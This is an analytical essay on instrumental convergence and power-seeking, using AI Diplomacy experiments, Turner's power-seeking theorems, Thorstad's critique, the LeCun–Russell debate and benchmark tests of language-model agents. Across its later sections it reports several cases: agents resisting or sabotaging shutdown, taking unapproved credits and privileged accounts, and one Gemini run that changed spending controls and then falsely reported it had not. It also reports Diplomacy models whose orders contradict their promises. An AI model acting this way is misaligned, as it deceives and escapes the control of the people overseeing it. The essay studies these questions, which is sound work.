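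The researchers compared the two versions of Diplomacy by counting "stolen" centers, which are those one player took from another, excluding neutral centers. Across games of several lengths, players stole centers at a much higher rate in standard Diplomacy than in Welfare Diplomacy. GPT-4 was about equally competent in both, as measured by its output format, the legality of its orders and how few centers remained neutral, so the gap probably isn't due to a failure to understand the welfare version.

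Mukobi and colleagues also read five of GPT-4's welfare games. In all of them, the players took neutral centers, soon began disbanding units and never rearmed. They rarely tried to enter a province that someone else occupied, and they didn't consider attacks in their private reasoning. When Austria and Turkey both planned to move to Bulgaria in spring 1901, Austria gave way after one message.

In standard Diplomacy, the same model formed alliances against third parties and attacked its neighbors, though it always described the attacks as defensive. In one game, Germany told France that the French fleet in Brest was a threat and that Germany would take Brest for security, although France starts every game with a fleet there. In another, Russia asked Austria to leave Galicia empty. Austria said its army would move on to Ukraine, leaving Galicia demilitarized, but it also ordered a second army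 into Galicia from Vienna.

These standard games still had much less conflict than games between people, so the comparison is between a fairly peaceful game and an extremely peaceful one.

Some of the peaceful play was poor. The researchers calculated what the models could have scored with a fixed policy in which every player takes a share of the neutral centers in the first year and disbands its units at once. Italy would then earn four points a year and the other six players five each. Every model ended up with fewer centers than under this policy, so it missed points it could have earned without fighting.

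Only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher welfare than players who chose their orders at random. Welfare here is the geometric mean of the seven players' yearly points, which falls sharply if any player does badly. Llama 2 took no additional centers, but this should not be read as restraint.

### The prompts changed along with the rules

Besides explaining the new scoring, the welfare prompt described the points as what a power has invested in its citizens' welfare. It said that players need some military strength to enforce agreements, but that with strong peaceful alliances "you might do well to actively disband some of your militaries".

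The standard prompt left all of this out, including the goal and the advice on disarming. It told the model that it was an expert AI playing Diplomacy but not what to aim for, so the model had to rely on what it had already learned about the game.

Duffy and colleagues found that changing the wording of their prompt for standard Diplomacy could have a large effect by itself. Some of the difference in stolen centers could likewise come from the words "welfare" and "peaceful" rather than from the points a player gives up for each army.

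Mukobi and colleagues varied the prompt. In one version, they renamed the points "Oppression Points" and described them as measuring investment in controlling citizens. In another, they dropped the advice about disarming. But they ran the full set of variations only on Claude Instant 1.2, the model with the lowest welfare, and got mixed results. The variations they tried on larger models either made no difference to welfare or lowered it. To find out how much the scoring rule matters, one would want GPT-4 to play both games with equally neutral prompts that state each game's goal and offer no advice.

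### Exploiters that disarm, attack and disarm again

A group of disarmed players is an obvious target. To measure how vulnerable the models were, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two of the seven players with exploiters, which follow a fixed schedule:

1. **Disarm.** The exploiter begins as an ordinary GPT-4 player and joins in the general disarmament.
2. **Conquer.** Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, DeepMind's no-press agent FPPI-2 takes over.
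3. **Disarm again.** When an exploiter has more than ten centers, or two years remain, GPT-4 takes over again and disbands units to collect points.

An exploiter profited even when acting alone. Pairs of exploiters conquered more of the map but had to share it, and they gained less by the researchers' measure, which counts only the less successful partner's result.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The researchers played one game for each choice of exploiter and compared the result with that power's average in five ordinary games. They reported the best of five choices, so one lucky game could raise the figure considerably.

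The transcripts show that the victims made exploitation easy. In one game the exploiter, playing Germany, had taken an English home center by spring 1905 and built three new units. England, which had no army left, wrote in its private reasoning that all the powers were upholding their non-aggression pacts. France told Germany where its only unit would stay. The following winter Austria noted that "Germany's military aggression worries me", but still disbanded its only unit to earn another point.

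In a game against two exploiters, Russia captured all of Turkey's centers. Turkey then wrote that it had maximized its welfare points by disbanding its army, although a player without centers or units earns no points for the rest of the game.

Because of these mistakes, the comparison with standard Diplomacy only weakly supports the idea that aggression depends on how the game is scored. If GPT-4 had been peaceful because it was maximizing points, it should have stopped being peaceful when peace began to lose it points. Instead it kept disarming next to an invader. That looks more like a model following the tone of its prompt and of the friendly messages it was reading than one weighing the points given up for an army against the value of what the army protects.

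The exploiters are better evidence that conquest can raise a score meant to reward peace. They gave up points to build and support units, then gained back more than they had lost. Units only subtract from the score in this game, so they were useful purely as a means to an end. But the centers they captured added points directly, so the exploiters' success doesn't show that territory would help an agent whose goal didn't count it.

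The exploiters' designers chose this strategy, including when to attack and when to disarm. FPPI-2 had trained for a game in which armies don't reduce a player's score, so it expanded without regard to welfare points. Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which worked significantly less well. Like DeepMind's Conditional Deviator, the experiment shows that a program written to exploit the other players will benefit. An agent trained only to earn welfare points might learn to do the same, but neither GPT-4 nor FPPI-2 had that training.

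The exploiters' gains also depended on their opponents. When all seven players were exploiters, welfare was lower than among seven ordinary GPT-4 players. An agent that learned by playing against GPT-4s would probably find that war raises its score, while one that learned against opponents who defend themselves might find that it never does.

### Other changes to the goal

Mukobi and colleagues also discuss a simpler change, though they report no games with it. The game would again end after a fixed number of years, but each player's score would be something like the square root of their number of centers. Going from five centers to six would then add 0.21 to the score, while falling to four would subtract 0.24, so an even gamble over one center would lower a player's expected score. Players could take the neutral centers and then stay on the defensive with their armies, which still wouldn't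 reduce their scores.

The researchers preferred their own variant because disarming safely takes more cooperation than leaving armies in place. The square-root version would be useful for a different purpose, since it makes conquest less valuable without penalizing players for keeping armies, and a prompt could explain it without mentioning peace or welfare.

Later researchers have mostly used Welfare Diplomacy to study other questions. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) studies translation errors by having Google's open model Gemma-4-31B play all seven powers. In five games with every player writing in English, welfare was high and conflicts were few. Welfare was lower when the players couldn't send messages or sent random ones, so the content of the messages seems to have helped them cooperate.

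This suggests the peacefulness wasn't unique to GPT-4. However, the games lasted only four years, just long enough for the conqueror in the worked example to break even. Mohammed and colleagues also had no standard games for comparison.

In a further 75 games, four powers wrote in English and three in another language, with a second model translating between them. The translators turned "disarmament" into its opposite 46 times. Games with more of these errors tended to have more conflicts (a correlation of 0.34) but not lower welfare (−0.04). The correlation with conflicts is modest and the errors were rare, but a proposal to disarm that is mistranslated as a proposal to arm could plausibly lead to conflict.

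*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reused the Welfare Diplomacy prompts in a benchmark of six strategy games. It scored six models on the centers they held, their welfare points, and how they treated allies. The main results combine these scores with scores from other games, so they don't show whether the models that took the most territory also earned the most welfare points.

Softmax's *Cogplomacy* is an ongoing league for players controlled by Claude. Unlike in Welfare Diplomacy, armies don't reduce a player's score. If nobody reaches 18 centers by the turn limit, the league uses proportional scoring. Entrants compete by writing the prompt that tells Claude how to play. Players can attach formal pledges to their messages, such as a promise to stay out of a province, and the program records every broken pledge as a stab. However, a stab may come from an entrant's instructions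 rather than Claude's own reasoning about the score.

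## Can gaining territory that is the score count as evidence of instrumental convergence?

Strong Diplomacy agents gain territory, whether their designers rewarded every capture, rewarded only the final result or set the goal in a prompt. Several teams built quite different systems and saw the same behavior, which looks like the kind of agreement that instrumental convergence would produce. The argument against reading it that way is short:

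1. Bostrom's thesis concerns agents with many different final goals.
2. Diplomacy agents all have much the same goal, which is to do well at Diplomacy.
3. That goal counts territory, always toward a solo and under most scoring rules in a draw as well.
4. A competent agent with this goal would take territory even in a world where agents with other goals had no use for resources.

We should therefore expect these agents to expand whether or not the instrumental convergence thesis is true, so seeing them expand is little evidence either way.

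A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports the instrumental convergence thesis. It is the probability of the observation if the thesis is true, divided by its probability if the thesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose someone starts at 50% and thinks a well-trained Diplomacy agent has a 98% chance of gaining territory if the thesis is true and 97% if it is false. The ratio is 0.98/0.97, or about 1.01, so watching the agent expand raises their confidence to 50.3%.

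Ten such agents would move them only to 52.6%. Even that overstates the change, because it counts the agents as independent evidence when they all play the same game and most learned from human games on the same website.

Suppose researchers train an agent on a goal unrelated to territory, and it gathers territory anyway. If the same person gives this an 80% chance if the thesis is true and a 30% chance if it is false, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, and their confidence in the thesis rises from 50% to 73%. All these probabilities are invented, but the contrast doesn't depend on their exact values, because in ordinary Diplomacy the rules make territory the score and the two probabilities therefore have to be close.

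### Early captures, sea provinces and equal draws

One reply is that if the reward comes only at the end of the game, a player gets no immediate reward for taking centers early. DORA, for example, had to learn for itself what early centers lead to.

An early supply center is a means, but only to gaining more centers, which are the score. Similarly, a person whose only aim is to retire rich will start investing at 25. Those investments are instrumental, but they don't show that people who want to write poetry also need money. DORA is evidence that an agent can discover a useful resource without being rewarded for having it, which the instrumental convergence thesis requires. It doesn't show whether agents with other goals would discover the same resource.

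Agents also seek things that don't count toward any score, which is stronger evidence of instrumental convergence than capturing centers early. Of the map's 75 provinces, 41 have no supply center, and players fight over them constantly. CICERO bargained over the English Channel, and Diplodocus-High left weak allies alone when it could have taken their centers.

Sea provinces and allies are also limited as evidence of instrumental convergence. Both agents learned from human games, so some of their behavior may be habit copied from human players. A sea province is useful only because of where it lies on this particular map. Allies are useful for a much wider range of goals, but keeping an ally often means leaving territory to somebody else, which is nearly the opposite of acquiring resources.

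Gaining territory is better evidence of instrumental convergence under draw-size scoring, where the survivors share a draw equally however many centers they hold. A player who takes an eleventh center without eliminating anyone must want it for something other than points in a draw. But 18 centers still win the game, and DeepMind's agents and SearchBot played under this rule only after training under rules that counted centers toward the score.

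DORA's games of France against Austria, where a win scored 1 and a loss 0, come closest to separating territory from score. Apart from any draws, a tenth center earned nothing by itself. But it was still one of the 18 that France needed to win, so gaining it was part of the goal itself.

Each of these replies identifies something useful for winning at Diplomacy. Calling it convergent requires evidence that agents with quite different goals would want it too.

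### Keeping the rules and changing the reward

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes that comparison mathematically. It describes an environment as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the reward function to find which actions are optimal for most possible reward functions.

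Suppose a robot will end up permanently either switched off or running in room A, B or C. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. The off state gets the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, or three-quarters, a robot that cares about its long-run average reward does best by staying on.

"Most" has a particular meaning in these theorems. Starting from any reward function, one swaps the rewards among the states in every possible way. An action wins if at least as many of these permutations favor it as favor the alternative. Under certain conditions, Turner and colleagues prove that the action keeping more options open wins. They also define the power of a state s as

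Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the best total reward an agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ determines how much later rewards count, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can stay in its current state or move permanently to another has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3.

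Their Pac-Man example is the closest to Diplomacy. It keeps the maze and the ghosts but replaces the usual score with all sorts of rewards. Most of these make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although hardly any resemble the original score. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the majority can be much larger than a bare one. In a small example, they raised the guaranteed share of reward functions that favor avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters. They also suggested that perhaps only one reward function in a million would favor Pac-Man's immediate death.

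One could treat Diplomacy the same way, keeping its rules and rewarding a player for having an army in Rome in 1910, making Turkey outlast Russia, or getting eliminated early. Units would probably help with most such goals, since a player with eight units can reach more final positions than a player with one. But researchers have changed the agents' training method many times and kept the goal nearly the same, so their results can't replace the comparison Turner and colleagues made.

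The theorems also don't automatically carry over to Diplomacy. They cover optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the whole state, and they don't model other agents who respond to a growing rival. A seventh center might give Germany another unit but turn four neighbors against it, leaving it with fewer options. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power disempowers other agents.

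Turner and Tadepalli extended the theory to agents that are not optimal, including ones that learn. The agent must be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

Turner has since criticized the 2019 paper on his website, turntrout, for treating reward as what a trained agent tries to maximize. A later version of the paper acknowledges this assumption in a footnote and adds that it is sometimes roughly true, as for a chess agent rewarded only for victory. It also seems roughly true of CICERO's planner, which explicitly compares expected scores. It is less true of the language model that learned to write duplicate diary entries, because it earned no reward for them.

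### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
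- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent with several values may pass up a useful resource because taking it would conflict with one of them.

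Most Diplomacy agents have nothing comparable to weigh against the score. CICERO's planner, for example, seeks a higher score with only a small penalty for departing from human play, so there is almost no gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. CICERO is therefore a poor guide to agents with other values. The Claude models that reportedly preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat might be closer to Thorstad's case, if they understood that they were losing.

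Thorstad objects mainly to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. Accepting this implication would give designers an easy safety measure. A defender of the theorems could reply that an intelligent agent would regard all those states as much the same, but could then no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

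The number of states depends partly on how finely someone chooses to divide the world, which seems a good objection to drawing predictions from that number alone. The objection is weaker where states differ in ways that matter for many goals. For example, a Diplomacy player with no units can't affect who holds Rome, however finely we describe the rest of the board.

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own reward function, not on permutations of it. He wouldn't rob an old lady crossing the street, even though he would if the values he gives to robbing and helping her were swapped. The permutations matter only if the agent was at real risk of acquiring one of them in training. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that people choose the rewards, so what matters is which ones they are likely to choose.

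Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they warn that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is about how far training can stray from what designers intend, and no theorem about permutations can settle that.

Thorstad argues that advanced systems would understand their instructions sensibly, and tested this by asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do during a task. In Diplomacy, for example, the orders language models submit can differ from what they promised other players.

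His criticism doesn't affect Goal Realization, which he doesn't dispute. DORA's games support one small instance of it, that units help an agent win at Diplomacy. They are far from supporting the catastrophic version.

### Did evolution put the conqueror in us?

Some critics of the instrumental convergence thesis would say that Diplomacy agents gain territory only because their designers chose a goal that counts it. In their view, the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argues that intelligence finds ways to reach a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he adds that human reasoning "comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing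 resources" because natural selection is competitive.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They write that intelligence, like horns, doesn't create a drive to dominate. Orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone and the females don't seek dominance. AI systems had no need to evolve a survival instinct, they argue, because they never went through natural selection. LeCun has kept to this view, and "World domination is a human desire" is a subheading in ThePrint's report on one of his talks.

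Programs that never evolved can conquer Europe on a Diplomacy board without refuting LeCun and Zador, who say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. People set these programs the goal of conquering Europe.

The agents do count as evidence against a stronger claim, that acquisitive behavior requires an evolved drive. Most of them are poor evidence even against that claim, because they learned from human games or writing. In an interview reported by the World Economic Forum (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that training AI systems to imitate people also gives them something like the human survival instinct. DORA provides the clearest evidence because it had nobody to imitate.

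The instrumental convergence thesis does not rely on an evolved drive. In an online exchange that followed LeCun and Zador's article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that disables the person, the optimal policy is to press the button. Russell stresses that nobody has given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

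Zador answered that attacking people is risky, because they may retaliate. Suppose the person has a chance p of switching the robot off. If the robot leaves the button alone, it has a 1 − p chance of fetching the coffee. If it presses the button and others then have a chance q of stopping it, its chance of fetching the coffee is 1 − q. Pressing is therefore better only when q is smaller than p. Russell's example sets q to zero, while Zador thinks it would usually be large. A Diplomacy player considering an attack faces the same comparison, since a capture removes one danger but may provoke several others.

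LeCun replied that the robot's reason to preserve itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct, and closely parallels Diplomacy games with a known end date, where a new unit is no use in the last fall. But for most of the game, new units are still useful.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behavior much more weakly than built-in objectives do. The Diplomacy planners suggest otherwise, at least for agents of their kind. CICERO's value function weights expected points equally, whether they come from holding a center or from using the unit it supports. GreedyBot, which was built to pursue nearby centers, took far less territory than agents that sought centers partly as a means to later gains.

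LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to leave out safeguards. Russell pointed out that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had pursued clicks before deciding that this was the wrong objective. Diplomacy also has a harmless example of how a goal can produce behavior people didn't intend. A language model rewarded for each message learned to send duplicates. Bengio summed up the exchange as a disagreement over whether people can reliably give machines the right values.

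In his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner writes that both sides should instead have asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it, given the environment and the goals the agent might have. Even if evolution produces survival instincts, he writes, it doesn't follow that a system that didn't evolve would lack them.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has recently revived the objection and applied it explicitly to instrumental convergence. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* summarizes his view that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions of their own. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* contrasts these narrow goals with the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every context. DORA fits his description well because it pursues territory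 only inside a game. Whether general-purpose agents also fit it depends on what they do when a resource would help with an ordinary task.

### Tests in which resources are not the goal

Researchers have begun to test for instrumental convergence directly, but the tests are easy to spoil. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes one in which a chatbot was instructed to advance renewable energy at all costs. It then learned from a company email that it would soon be shut down and how it might copy itself to another server. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton took the result to show that chatbots want to survive as people do. When the magazine asked whether the model really had a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will see that it needs to survive. That explanation is possible, but a model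 that follows such heavy hints may only be acting out the scenario the researchers wrote.

In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tried to test ten language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without giving them hints. The models were given seven ordinary office tasks to do through a command line. Each task has an approved procedure and a shortcut that breaks a policy. The prompt doesn't mention the shortcut, so the model has to find it among the files and tools.

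In one task, a cloud service is about to slow down because its team has overspent. The model may scale the service back or ask for an extension, but it could also take credits from another team without approval. In another, the model has to finish some analyses before its virtual machine shuts down, and it could interfere with the shutdown. In a third, the model has a computing job with a deadline and could submit the job through a more privileged account that isn't its own.

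The researchers ran every task in eight versions, three times for each model, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the computer's final state to see whether the model had used the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on the model's own account. The researchers counted 86 shortcuts, or 5.1% of runs, including two cases they added by hand.

| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate |
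|---|---|---|
| Approved procedure blocked | Standard version | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut permitted | Standard version | +6.2 points |
| Policy worded vaguely | Standard version | +4.8 points |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Permitted, useful shortcut | −7.6 points |

Each version had 210 runs, so the largest effect is 33 more shortcuts, and the effect in the last row is 16 fewer. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

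This is better evidence than expansion in Diplomacy because the result could easily have gone the other way. If the models had used shortcuts out of habit or confusion, making a shortcut useless should have changed little. But the models had permission to use the shortcut in both versions, so the comparison shows that usefulness affects whether they take it but does not show that they will break a rule to do so. The blocked procedure is a better test of rule-breaking, and some models did break the rule there. Typically they tried the approved route first and turned to the shortcut when that failed.

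Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, with rates of about 17% each, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never used a shortcut. The other eight models together did so in 2.2% of their runs. Results concentrated in two closely related models are not enough to support a thesis about most intelligent agents, although the thesis could still hold if some agents didn't pursue a resource they had been told to leave alone.

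The tasks differ just as much. Three of them produced 73 of the cases. One of those three is the task with the overspent budget, where having enough credits is very nearly the assigned goal, a difficulty similar to the one with supply centers. The computing task is closer to Omohundro's chess robot, but it was one of four tasks that together produced only 13 cases.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say their results don't confirm the thesis, since they record behavior and not its motive. They also count some shortcuts that fall outside the usual list of convergent goals. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three most productive tasks, 13 of 18 runs with a blocked procedure ended in a shortcut. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the problem, so the models' pursuit of a useful means was evidently easy to interrupt.

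One Gemini run is also relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, because it shows that a model can state the right principle after acting against it. Gemini changed the controls that limited spending, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them because this would have broken the rules.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe similarly mixed results from earlier tests. Models often sabotaged their own shutdown during simple math tasks, but a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Hopman and colleagues tested for self-preservation, resource acquisition and goal protection in realistic settings. They found low rates of these behaviors, but the rates were very sensitive to prompt wording that encouraged the models to act independently.

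The office tasks also require only a limited amount of any resource. When the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it took 500 from the other team and stopped. No task gave a model a reason to take more, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would keep gathering resources after it had enough, as a Diplomacy player with seventeen centers does.
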